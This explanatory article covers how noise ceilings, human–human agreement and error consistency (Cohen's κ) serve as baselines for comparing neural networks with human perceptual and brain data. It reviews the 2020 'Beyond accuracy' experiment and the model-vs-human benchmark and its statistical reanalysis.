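# Human agreement and noise ceilings as baselines for comparing models with people

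## Why a model's score needs a human baseline

Researchers in psychology and neuroscience often test an artificial neural network by giving it the same items as people, such as photographs to name or odours to rate, and measuring how similar the two sets of responses are. The resulting score may be a correlation, a measure of whether people and the network fail on the same items, or a measure of how accurately the network's internal activity predicts a brain recording. A human baseline is a second score, which researchers get by applying the same measure to people alone. Two common baselines are human–human agreement, which is the similarity between different people's responses to the same items, and the noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the best score a model could reach given the variability in the data. The two can differ a good deal on the same data.

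Suppose a model's responses have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with people's, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. If two people doing the task correlate at 0.9 with each other, the model's score is poor, and it is missing much of what people have in common. If two people correlate at only 0.5, the model is as close to a person as another person is. Interpreting the model's score therefore requires data on how well people agree with each other.

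*Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024) compares models with people's ratings of odours on descriptors such as "fishy" and "floral". For two datasets with several raters per odour, the paper correlates each participant's ratings with the mean rating across participants. The average correlation was 0.28 in one dataset and 0.70 in the other. A model that correlated at 0.28 with individual raters would have reached the limit set by human agreement in the noisier dataset, but only 40% of the limit in the cleaner one.

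### Three sources of variation in a response

One person's ratings of a set of items vary from item to item for three reasons. Some of the variation is shared with other people, because nearly everyone rates certain items above others. Some comes from stable preferences or habits particular to that person, which would show up again if they repeated the task a week later. The rest is within-person noise, which occurs when the same person responds differently to the same item on different occasions.

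Individual differences can be large. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, people arranged images of objects by similarity. Their judgments correlated significantly above zero in all but two of the 120 pairs of participants. However, one participant reported arranging the objects by shape instead of by category, and that person's judgments were closer to simple models based on image features than to the other participants' judgments.

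Separating individual differences from noise requires asking each person more than once. If two people disagree about a face in a single round of ratings, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have answered carelessly. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, made this point against the prevalent view in facial attractiveness research that raters largely agree. Two individual raters typically correlate between 0.3 and 0.5, which looks more like weak agreement. But he gave the hypothetical example of two judges who correlate at 0.40 with each other and at only 0.40 with their own earlier ratings. In that case, everything stable in their judgments is shared, and the low correlation between them is entirely due to noise.

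### A worked example

Suppose each person's responses have a variance of 1, and so a standard deviation of 1. The shared part accounts for 0.5 of that variance, individual differences for 0.2 and within-person noise for 0.3. A response is then S + I + E, for shared, individual and error. We assume that the three parts are unrelated, that one person's I is unrelated to anyone else's, and that the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on any other. The correlation between two sets of responses is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here, the covariance is the variance of the parts the two sets have in common.

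Two people share only S, so their covariance is 0.5. With both standard deviations equal to 1, their correlation is 0.5 / (1 × 1) = 0.50.

When one person answers twice, both S and I stay the same. The covariance between the two rounds is therefore 0.5 + 0.2, and they correlate at 0.70. Statisticians call this correlation the reliability of the responses.

A perfect model of the shared part outputs only S, with no noise or individual part. Its covariance with a person is again 0.5, but its variance is also 0.5, so its standard deviation is √0.5. Its correlation with a person is 0.5 / (√0.5 × 1) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

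A perfect model of one individual outputs S + I. Its output has a covariance of 0.7 with that person's responses and a standard deviation of √0.7, so the correlation is 0.7 / √0.7 = √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

No model can beat this last value on a new round of that person's answers. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a blog post that gives the general proof, defines the ceiling as the highest correlation that any function of the items could achieve with the measurements. The function that achieves it is the reproducible signal, meaning the average response to each item over endless repetitions. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which is the signal's share of the total variance.

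Hönekopp's first experiment measured all three parts. In it, 31 people rated 77 photographs of faces on a seven-point scale, twice, a week apart. Differences between faces on which the judges agreed made up 34.0% of the variance, stable preferences of particular judges for particular faces made up 32.7%, and error made up 18.2%. Most of the rest arose because some judges gave higher ratings overall, which does not affect a correlation. Rescaled to add up to 1, the three parts are about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. By the reasoning above, two judges should correlate at 0.40 and one judge's two sessions at 0.79. Hönekopp observed 0.40 and 0.39 between judges in the two sessions, and 0.74 on average within a judge, so the simple additive account fits fairly well. On these data, a perfect model of shared taste would correlate with a judge at about 0.63, and a model that had completely learned one judge's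 tastes would reach between 0.86 and 0.89.

### Whether a model could do better, and whether it is like a person

Researchers compare a model's score with the noise ceiling to judge whether any model could score higher. To judge whether the model resembles a person as closely as another person does, they compare its score with human–human agreement.

In the worked example, the model that scored 0.5 matches human–human agreement exactly but is far below the ceiling. If it has learned nothing specific to individual people, its correlation with a person equals its correlation with the shared part of people's responses multiplied by 0.71. Its correlation with the shared part is therefore 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71, which squares to 0.5, so the model misses half of what people have in common. One person's responses also correlate with the shared part at only 0.71, because individual differences and noise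 make up the other half of the variance. A modeller who stops when a model matches human–human agreement can therefore leave a lot unexplained.

The ceiling depends on what the model has access to. A model that gives everyone the same answer cannot score above 0.71 on average. Each model in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), for example, produced one ranking for all participants who saw the same set of faces. The participants' rankings varied, so even an ideal model would have disagreed with some of them. A model with parameters tuned to each person can score above 0.71 and approach 0.84.

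Studies differ in whether they count individual differences between subjects as noise. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, a brain-imaging study, includes them in its measurement noise along with scanner noise, which leads to the lower ceiling. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) count as signal everything reproducible under the conditions of a recording, which include the subject's identity. This leads to the higher ceiling. They add that a test of whether a model captures what is common to brains should count only the signals that most subjects share, which would lower the ceiling. Both conventions are defensible, so readers need to know which one a paper used to interpret a result such as "80% of the noise ceiling".

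A model's correlation with a person can exceed the reliability of 0.70, which is the correlation between that person's two rounds of answers, because both rounds contain noise and a model's output need not. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree et al., 2025) describes a similar mistake with split-half reliability, which researchers compute by correlating one half of the repeated measurements with the other. People read this figure as the highest correlation a model could reach, when it is the largest share of variance a model could explain. The paper's literature survey suggests that this misreading is the most common interpretation. It makes models look closer to the limit than they are. A model that correlates at 0.60 with a person has reached 72% of the true limit of 0.84, but seems to have reached 86% if the limit is taken to be 0.70.

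### Scoring above human–human agreement

In the worked example, a perfect model of the shared part correlates with each person at 0.71, well above the 0.50 between two people. The model scores higher because it has none of the noise or quirks that people have, which does not mean it is more human than they are. Each person correlates with the shared part at 0.71, so two people correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50. When the model replaces one of the two people, only one factor of 0.71 remains.

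Other measurements would distinguish this model from a person. It gives identical answers when asked twice, whereas a person's two rounds correlate at 0.70. Two copies of the model correlate at 1, whereas two people correlate at 0.50. The model responds like an average person, which no actual participant does. A score above human–human agreement is still evidence that the model predicts people well, because only a model that closely tracks the shared part of their responses can reach it. But predicting people well is different from being a typical member of the group.

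In this example, a model that scores below 0.50 is less like a person than another person is. A model that scores between 0.50 and 0.71 predicts a person better than another person's answers would, but leaves some of the shared variance unexplained. A model that consistently scores above 0.71 must have learned something about the particular individuals. These boundaries are averages, and scores for real pairs of people vary around 0.50. Judging whether a model's 0.45 or 0.55 is unusual therefore requires the human distribution, which is the spread of similarity scores when each person is compared with other people.

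### One person, an average of people, and oneself

A human baseline also depends on whether the comparison is with one person or with an average of several. Averaging reduces individual quirks and noise but keeps what people share, so everything correlates more highly with the average than with a single person. With n people, the average has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/n, because the shared half of the variance stays the same and the other half is divided by n. The values below are calculated from this formula and the variance shares in the worked example.

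| Target of the comparison | A person outside the target | The model that scored 0.50 | A perfect model of the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Average of nine people | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Average of a very large group | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Model and human scores can be compared fairly only within the same row. It is easy to mix rows by mistake because many papers average their human data before they score a model. The model that scored 0.50 exactly matches people in every row, but comparing its 0.67 against the nine-person average with the 0.50 between two individuals makes it appear to do better than people.

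Highly reliable average ratings are also weak evidence that individual judges agree. Hönekopp calculated that 80 judges whose ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10 would produce average ratings with a reliability of 0.90. In his own data, the average ratings had a reliability of 0.95, while two judges' ratings correlated at 0.40.

A person's correlation with the group average is inflated when the average includes that person, because it partly measures their agreement with themselves. With ten people in the group, each correlates at 0.74 with the average of all ten and at 0.67 with the average of the other nine. The true value for a perfect shared model, 0.71, lies between these figures, which is why researchers often report both as bounds on a noise ceiling. The smell ceilings of 0.28 and 0.70 are correlations with a mean across all participants, so they are somewhat too high.

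In the worked example, people correlate with themselves at 0.70 and with a very large group at 0.71, but the two figures are close only because of the shares chosen. Individual differences raise a person's agreement with themselves but not with the group, and noise affects both sets of responses in the first comparison but only the person's in the second. If individual differences were 0.4 and noise 0.1, self-agreement would rise to 0.90, while two people would still correlate at 0.50 and a person with a very large group at 0.71.

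The human baseline has to come from the items on which the model was scored, because none of these baselines carries over from one set of items to another. Hönekopp re-analysed his three experiments after splitting the faces into those of middling attractiveness and those near either extreme. The shared variance averaged 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the extreme ones, while the variance from individual taste was nearly the same, at 0.64 and 0.68. If noise stayed at about the level he measured for the full sets, that change alone would raise the correlation between two judges from roughly 0.1 to above 0.5, with the same judges and task. The kind of item also matters. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used Hönekopp's methods and found personal taste particularly strong for abstract artworks.

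### The same problem in brain recordings

Brain recordings have the same three sources of variation, and the scanner or electrode also adds noise. Researchers use two main methods to compare a model with a brain.

One way to compare a model with a brain uses the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of how differently a brain or model responds to each pair of stimuli. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Researchers compute one RDM for a brain region and another from the model's responses to the same stimuli, and measure how well the model's RDM predicts the brain's, for instance with a correlation. They then test whether some models predict it better than others. Because both RDMs compare pairs of stimuli, researchers don't have to decide which artificial unit corresponds to which neuron.

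The other method produces a brain score, which measures how well a model's internal activations predict recorded brain responses. Maier and colleagues explain that researchers typically fit a linear mapping from the model's activations to the recorded signal on part of the data, then test its predictions on the rest. They can fit the mapping separately for each subject, so a brain score can reflect some of what is specific to one brain, as the model tuned to an individual does in the worked example. A model with a fixed RDM makes the same prediction for everyone.

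Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) observe in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that the similarity between two individuals' brain responses is typically lower than the noise ceiling from repeated measurements of the same participants. They want researchers to report both human baselines.

Some experiments cannot provide the within-person figure. People process a story differently the second time they hear it, so a second hearing is not a true repetition. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* therefore estimates its ceiling from agreement between listeners, and cautions that this may work less well where brain organisation varies considerably between individuals. With the shares from the worked example, such an estimate would be near 0.71, and a model with a mapping fitted to each listener could exceed it without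 any error in the data.

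## The 2020 experiment on whether people and networks err on the same images

Unlike ratings of a photograph, answers naming the object in it are either right or wrong. The usual score is accuracy, the share of right answers, but two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency (κ), which measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images. They compared people with convolutional neural networks, which were then a standard kind of network for recognising images. On most of their tests, the networks agreed with people only slightly more than chance.

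These networks date from 2012 (AlexNet) to 2019 (CORnet-S), so their scores are not evidence about current models, but many later comparisons of people and machines use the same method.

### From overall accuracy to single trials

The idea comes from a 1964 paper on hearing by David Green, who called it "molecular psychophysics". Psychophysics is the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, and Green argued that its goal should be to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. Overall accuracy discards those individual responses, and averaging across many people discards even more information. Green also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models became more advanced. If two models are both right 95% of the time, their errors might still show which is more like a person.

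Jacob Cohen published the formula for kappa (κ) in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two raters. Researchers usually apply it to the categories the raters choose, but Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied it only to whether each answer was right or wrong. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes the same cat for a truck, their answers count as a match because both are wrong. A high κ therefore means that two observers tend to get the same images wrong, though their wrong answers may differ.

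### How to calculate error consistency

Two highly accurate observers agree often even if their errors are independent. If each is 95% accurate, they would match on 90.5% of images by chance. The calculation removes this chance agreement.

Call the two accuracies p₁ and p₂. If the errors are unrelated, both observers are right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both are wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The sum is the expected agreement:

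expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers were right or both were wrong. Error consistency is then:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is what the numerator would be if the observers matched on every image. κ is 1 if the observers match on every image, 0 if they match as often as chance predicts, and negative if they match less often.

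Suppose two people each name the objects in 160 images and each get 120 right, an accuracy of 0.75. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement (both right or both wrong) is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, or 100 images. If they actually agree on 120, κ is (120 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.33.

A model gets 88 of the same 160 images right, an accuracy of 0.55. Its expected agreement with one of these people is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525, or 84 images. If the model and that person are both right or both wrong on 88 images, κ is (88 − 84) / (160 − 84) = 0.05.

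| | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 160 | 120 and 120 | 120 and 88 |
| Both right | 100 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Matches observed | 120 | 88 |
| Matches expected by chance | 100 | 84 |
| κ | 0.33 | 0.05 |

In both comparisons, the observers share 20 errors. Two people with 40 errors each would share 10 by chance, so 20 is twice the expected number. The model makes 72 errors and would share 18 with the person by chance, so 20 is barely more than expected. If we also count the images both observers get right, the model and the person match on four more images than expected, and the two people match on 20 more. With only 160 images, chance could easily produce four extra matches but would very rarely produce 20.

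Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete meaning for two observers with equal accuracy. If the second observer copies the first on some images and is right or wrong independently, at the same accuracy, on the rest, κ is the share of images on which the second copies the first. The two people in the example agree as much as if one had copied the other on a third of the images.

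### The images, the people and the networks

The main human data came from an earlier study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200 milliseconds. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the visual system, because most of the networks process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as cat, chair or truck.

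*Beyond accuracy* used three of the study's experiments. Each had ten participants, and nobody took part in more than one.

- **Cue-conflict images** combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. Each person saw 1,280 of them.
- **Edge images** look like line drawings. The researchers made 160 by running an edge detector on photographs.
- **Silhouettes** show an object filled in with black on a white background. There were 160 of these as well.

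The 2018 study started only from pictures that four standard networks had classified correctly. So when a network fails on an edge image or a silhouette, the change to the picture is probably the cause.

Cue-conflict images have no obvious right answer, and participants were told so in the instructions. The 2020 analysis counts the shape category as correct, so an observer who calls the elephant-skinned cat an elephant makes an error, even though that answer reasonably describes the texture.

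Sixteen of the networks were ready-made models from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They included AlexNet and several versions of the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet designs. They were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 narrow classes. To get an answer in one of the 16 broad categories, the researchers averaged each network's probabilities over the narrow classes in each category, such as the breeds of dog.

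The seventeenth network, CORnet-S, was a more ambitious attempt to model the brain. Its developers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the series of brain areas involved in recognising objects. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning that its processing includes loops, and the researchers compared it with ResNet-50, a standard network without loops.

### What the experiment found

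On cue-conflict images, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and networks, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the brain, therefore agreed with people no more than ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and slightly less than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The highest κ between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest κ between two people.

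The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Their errors were far more alike than those of two people, even though CORnet-S has recurrent connections. This result is compatible with the claim that CORnet-S predicts brain activity well. In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Beyond accuracy* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that a network can resemble the brain in its internal activity and still differ from people in its final answers.

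Networks agreed with one another more than people did in all three experiments. The accuracies in the table are averages of the paper's individual figures.

| Images | κ between people | κ between networks | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of the 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Edges | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

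Networks of the same design agreed most on average, but the highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in both depth and wiring. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that all the networks they tested use fairly similar strategies. This matters to engineers who pool the answers of several networks, because pooling helps most when the networks fail on different images.

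Shared training data may explain some of the agreement between networks, since they all learned from ImageNet. Within-person noise also lowers the agreement between people, and the networks have no such noise. The higher κ between networks alone therefore does not show that people's strategies vary more than networks' do.

The gap between people and networks was smaller on silhouettes, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more with people on them. ImageNet accuracy explained about 25% of the variation in κ between networks and individual people on silhouettes. It explained less than 1% on cue-conflict and edge images, so years of progress on ImageNet had not made the networks' errors on those images more like people's.

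People and networks were also closest in accuracy on silhouettes. A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that this was why the gap in κ was smaller there. The experiment can't rule that out, because the type of image and the difference in accuracy changed together.

### Do different errors mean different strategies?

The paper concludes that people and these networks are very likely using different strategies. It treats consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. To show why they are not sufficient, it gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort a list into the same order by different steps.

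The conclusion about people and networks depends on the other half of the claim, that a shared strategy always produces consistent errors. If so, inconsistent errors rule out a shared strategy. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper assumed this and gave little evidence for it. Noise and differences in accuracy both create problems for the assumption.

Suppose two people use exactly the same strategy on 160 images. Both always get 80 easy images right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the 80 hard ones right. On average, each person gets 120 right, and the two match on all 80 easy images and 40 of the hard ones. Those 120 matches give a κ of 0.33, the same as in the earlier example and almost the same as the human figure for cue-conflict images. If each person instead had an independent 75% chance of getting each of the 160 images right, their expected κ would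 be about 0, even though their strategies would still be identical.

Two observers who share a strategy must make consistent errors only if each would repeat the same errors on seeing the images again. A low κ is therefore compatible with a shared strategy when responses are noisy. Participants saw each image once, so the experiment did not measure how often they would repeat their errors. But noise does not easily explain the gap between people and networks, because it also lowers κ between two people, where both sets of answers are noisy. If the networks shared people's strategy and had similar accuracy, noise would not explain why ResNet-50 has a κ of 0.068 with people, while people have a κ of 0.331 with each other.

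The networks' accuracy, however, differed from people's. Someone who takes off their glasses may go on recognising objects in the same way while making many more errors. Klein and colleagues stress that a large accuracy mismatch keeps κ low even when the errors overlap as much as they can. On the cue-conflict images, people gave the shape answer 77.5% of the time on average, and ResNet-50 gave it 18% of the time. If an average person was right on every image that ResNet-50 got right, the two would match on 40.5% of the images, against 32.4% expected by chance, which gives a κ of only 0.12. ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half of this maximum, and it could not have reached the human figure of 0.331 with these accuracies.

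The cue-conflict κ values are therefore weak evidence that people and networks fail on unrelated images. The answers themselves are better evidence that people and networks use different strategies. In the 2018 study, when the answer was either the shape or the texture category, people chose shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. ResNet-50's texture answers also account for much of its low accuracy, because the analysis counts them as errors.

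The 2020 paper also supports this reading with a comparison of networks that relied on shape to different degrees, some of which had trained on pictures with altered textures. A network that chose shape 21.4% of the time had a κ of 0.068 with people, and one that chose shape 81.4% of the time had a κ of 0.195. Relying on shape brought the errors closer to people's, but κ remained well below the 0.331 between people. Part of the increase may have come from accuracy, because the scoring counts shape answers as correct.

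The best way to remove the accuracy problem is to use images on which people and networks do equally well. NeurIPS reviewers asked for such a comparison, and the published paper includes one with ordinary ImageNet photographs, on which both people and networks were about 96% accurate. The average κ was 0.45 between networks and 0.37 between people. Networks again agreed less with people than people did with each other, so the accuracy mismatch cannot fully explain the gap.

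This result is less certain than the others because the human figure comes from a single pair of people, who made few errors to compare. At 96% accuracy, each person gets about four images in every hundred wrong, and a κ of 0.37 means they share one or two of those errors. A few different answers could change κ noticeably.

Even a gap that survives these checks may not come from a difference in what most people would call strategy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann use the word to mean the whole algorithm that leads from an image to an answer. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested that people and networks might reason about objects in much the same way but differ in an early step, such as how they represent colour, and so err on different images. That would still count as a different strategy under the paper's definition, but the difference would be much smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests.

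Another reviewer objected that people see edges and silhouettes throughout their lives, while these networks had trained only on photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reply in the paper that artificial images have often revealed how a visual system works, as when neuroscientists used simple bars to discover what individual cells respond to. The networks still did not behave like people on these images, but their training may be part of the reason, because the same network design might make errors more like people's after different training. The rise in κ from 0.068 to 0.195 is some evidence that it would.

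## The model-vs-human benchmark and its statistical reanalysis

Nearly all the networks in the 2020 experiment had learned from the same collection of photographs, so it was unclear whether other training would make their errors more like people's. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 52 models, some trained on hundreds of millions of images. The team released the images, human responses and code as a benchmark called model-vs-human. Klein and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2020 or 2021 paper, later reanalysed the benchmark and found that differences in accuracy still affect the scores, and that it has too little human data to tell many of the models apart.

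### The images, the people and the models

The benchmark has 17 sets of images. Five consist of sketches, edge images, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs redone in the style of a painting. The other twelve contain photographs that the researchers altered, for example by adding noise, blurring, lowering the contrast or rotating. Most of these twelve have several levels of distortion, each a separate condition with 160 to 640 images.

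Four people saw each of the twelve altered-photograph sets, and between five and ten saw each of the others. Geirhos and colleagues count 90 people and 85,120 trials, where a trial is one person's response to one image. The edge, silhouette and cue-conflict responses come from the 2018 study, so 60 of the people and 69,120 of the trials were new. The researchers tested a few people on many images in a controlled laboratory because online experiments with larger groups give noisier data. Since only four people saw most image sets, the human baseline for each of those sets comes from six pairs of people.

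Of the 52 models, 24 were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Eight were self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, and five were trained on images altered to cause errors. Another five were vision transformers, a newer design that does not rely on convolutions. Nine had conventional designs but were trained on many more images, between 14 million and 940 million. The last was CLIP, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text.

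To get a model's overall κ, the researchers calculate its κ with each person in a condition, then average over people, over the conditions in an image set, and finally over the 17 sets. Every set counts equally, so the 160 silhouettes have as much weight as the 1,280 cue-conflict images. For the human baseline, the researchers put one person in the model's place and compare them with each of the others who saw the same set, so both figures measure agreement with one person at a time.

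The scores leave out the easiest condition in each set of altered photographs, because it does not test unfamiliar images. They also leave out conditions where people averaged less than 20% correct. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right about 6% of the time, and comparing patterns of errors means little when most answers are guesses.

### What larger training sets changed

The best models had caught up with people in accuracy. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, was far more accurate. κ improved less than accuracy did. The table shows six of the models and the share of images on which each model and a person were both right or both wrong.

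| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Share of images that match | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.165 |

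CLIP had the highest κ of the 52 models, but people agreed with one another considerably more. Klein and colleagues put the difference between people and models at roughly 0.2.

A regression across the 52 models explained about half of the variation in κ. Larger training sets were associated with higher κ, and transformers scored somewhat higher than convolutional networks. But a larger training set did not guarantee a higher κ. For example, Noisy Student had almost the same κ as AlexNet, which is far less accurate and was trained on a tiny fraction of the images.

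Geirhos and colleagues also tried to find out why CLIP did so well. To test whether better labels were the reason, they used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this brought no clear improvement. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer also did poorly. They concluded that CLIP's design and its training on text mattered in combination, since neither explained the result alone.

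The gap between people and models varied by dataset. On sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, people were generally more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. CLIP and the SWSL models came close to human–human agreement on sketches. On the other twelve datasets, the best models were more accurate than people, the gap in κ was large, and more accurate models did not have a higher κ.

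The paper also looked for the cause of the strong agreement between networks. If networks err alike because they learn from the same photographs, changing a network's training data should change its errors more than changing its design. This was true on all five sets the researchers checked. On edge images, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but both trained on ImageNet. It was 0.10 between two copies of ResNet-50, one of which had trained on photographs with altered textures. On silhouettes the difference was much smaller, 0.71 against 0.67. Different training can also change a network's accuracy, which may account for some of the drop in κ.

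### κ as a share of copied answers

In the copying model that Klein and colleagues proposed, κ equals c, the share of copied results, when both observers have the same accuracy p.

The two always match on the copied images. On the others, they match at the rate expected by chance, e = p² + (1 − p)². The observed agreement is therefore c + (1 − c)e, and putting this into the formula for κ gives:

κ = [c + (1 − c)e − e] / (1 − e) = c(1 − e) / (1 − e) = c

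If the accuracies differ, κ also depends on the difference. Let p₁ be the accuracy of the observer who is copied and p₂ the accuracy of the one who copies. Then:

κ = c × 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected)

The factor after c is 1 when the accuracies are equal. In the invented example with 160 images, the person was right on 75% and the model on 55%, so the factor is 0.79. Their κ of 0.05 corresponds to the model copying about 7% of the person's results. The difference in accuracy explains little of this low score, because correcting for it still leaves very little agreement beyond chance.

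### How accuracy mismatch limits κ

Differences in accuracy kept κ low on the cue-conflict images in 2020. Any two accuracies limit how often a person and a model can agree. If the person gets 120 of 160 images right and the model gets 152 right, the model must be right on at least 32 images that the person gets wrong, so they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 128.

The table gives the highest κ that observers of different accuracies can reach with this person if their errors overlap with the person's as much as possible.

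| Second observer's right answers | Most matches possible | Matches expected by chance | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (35%) | 96 | 68 | 0.30 |
| 88 (55%) | 128 | 84 | 0.58 |
| 104 (65%) | 144 | 92 | 0.76 |
| 120 (75%) | 160 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 136 (85%) | 144 | 108 | 0.69 |
| 152 (95%) | 128 | 116 | 0.27 |
| 160 (100%) | 120 | 120 | 0.00 |

The limit falls quickly as a model becomes more accurate than the person. A model with 95% accuracy makes only eight errors. Even if the person also missed all eight of those images, κ would be 0.27, less than the 0.33 for two people who each made 40 errors and shared only half of them. An observer who makes no errors always has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes some, and κ is undefined if both observers are perfect.

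Geirhos and colleagues had already derived limits on κ in 2020, but from expected agreement rather than from the two accuracies. Observers with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.95 have an expected agreement of 0.725, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 1. Two equally accurate observers with that expected agreement could reach 1, but this pair can reach only 0.27.

People who see the same images tend to have similar accuracies. When Klein and colleagues plotted the accuracies of every pair in the benchmark, two people were closer in accuracy than a person and a model. In many conditions, the model's accuracy differed so much from the person's that the maximum possible κ was very low. We would therefore expect human pairs to score higher based on their accuracies alone, without considering which images they got wrong.

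This may explain part of the pattern in the 2021 results. On the five sets where people did better than the models, a more accurate model was closer to human accuracy, so its κ could rise further. On the other twelve, where the best models were more accurate than people, further gains moved them away from human accuracy and lowered the limit on κ. Noisy Student, the clearest case, matched people on a larger share of images than any other model, but had one of the lower κ values because chance alone would produce many of those matches.

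Dropping the conditions with a large mismatch would not solve the problem, because different models would lose different conditions and their final scores would no longer be comparable. Klein and colleagues recommend making the images hard enough that people get half of them right. The factor in the copying formula is then 1 for every model, so κ equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret but does not remove the limit. If a person is right on 80 of 160 images and a model on 152, their κ cannot exceed 0.10, because a model that is nearly always right can copy very few of the person's errors.

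### How uncertain the scores are

The 2021 paper gave the models' scores without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added them with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the existing data. For one person and one model, it works as follows:

1. List the images and record, for each one, whether the person was right and whether the model was right.
2. Draw the same number of images from the list at random, returning each to the list before the next draw. Some images will come up several times and others not at all. Each image keeps both of its results.
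3. Calculate κ for the drawn images.
4. Repeat the draw many times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the κ values is the confidence interval.

Klein and colleagues resampled the benchmark's images 10,000 times. Each time, they repeated the whole calculation, averaging over people, conditions and image sets, to get a new score for each model and a new ranking.

The intervals for a single comparison are wide. In simulations of two equally accurate observers with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials, which is about as large as the difference between people and models in the benchmark. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. For observers with 75% accuracy, a standard approximation gives a width of about 0.31 for 160 trials, 0.20 for 400 and 0.12 for 1,000.

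Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer. They also suggest choosing images on which accuracy is around 75%, and never more than 90%. The 75% target is higher than the 50% at which κ is easiest to interpret, but psychophysicists often aim for a similar level because people lose motivation when a task is too hard. When accuracy is close to 100%, some bootstrap draws contain no errors from one of the observers, which makes κ zero and pulls the estimate below its true value. The same problem arises when an observer is almost always wrong.

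No condition in the twelve altered-photograph sets has 1,000 images. The final scores are steadier than the κ for any single condition because they average over many conditions, but their intervals were still fairly wide, and each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The human–human score remained above the models' scores, so the finding that people agree more with each other than with models does not depend on which images happened to be chosen.

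### How stable the ranking is

Klein and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how much the ranking of models changed between resamples. A pair of models is concordant if it has the same order in both rankings and discordant if the order is reversed. τ is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs, so it is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

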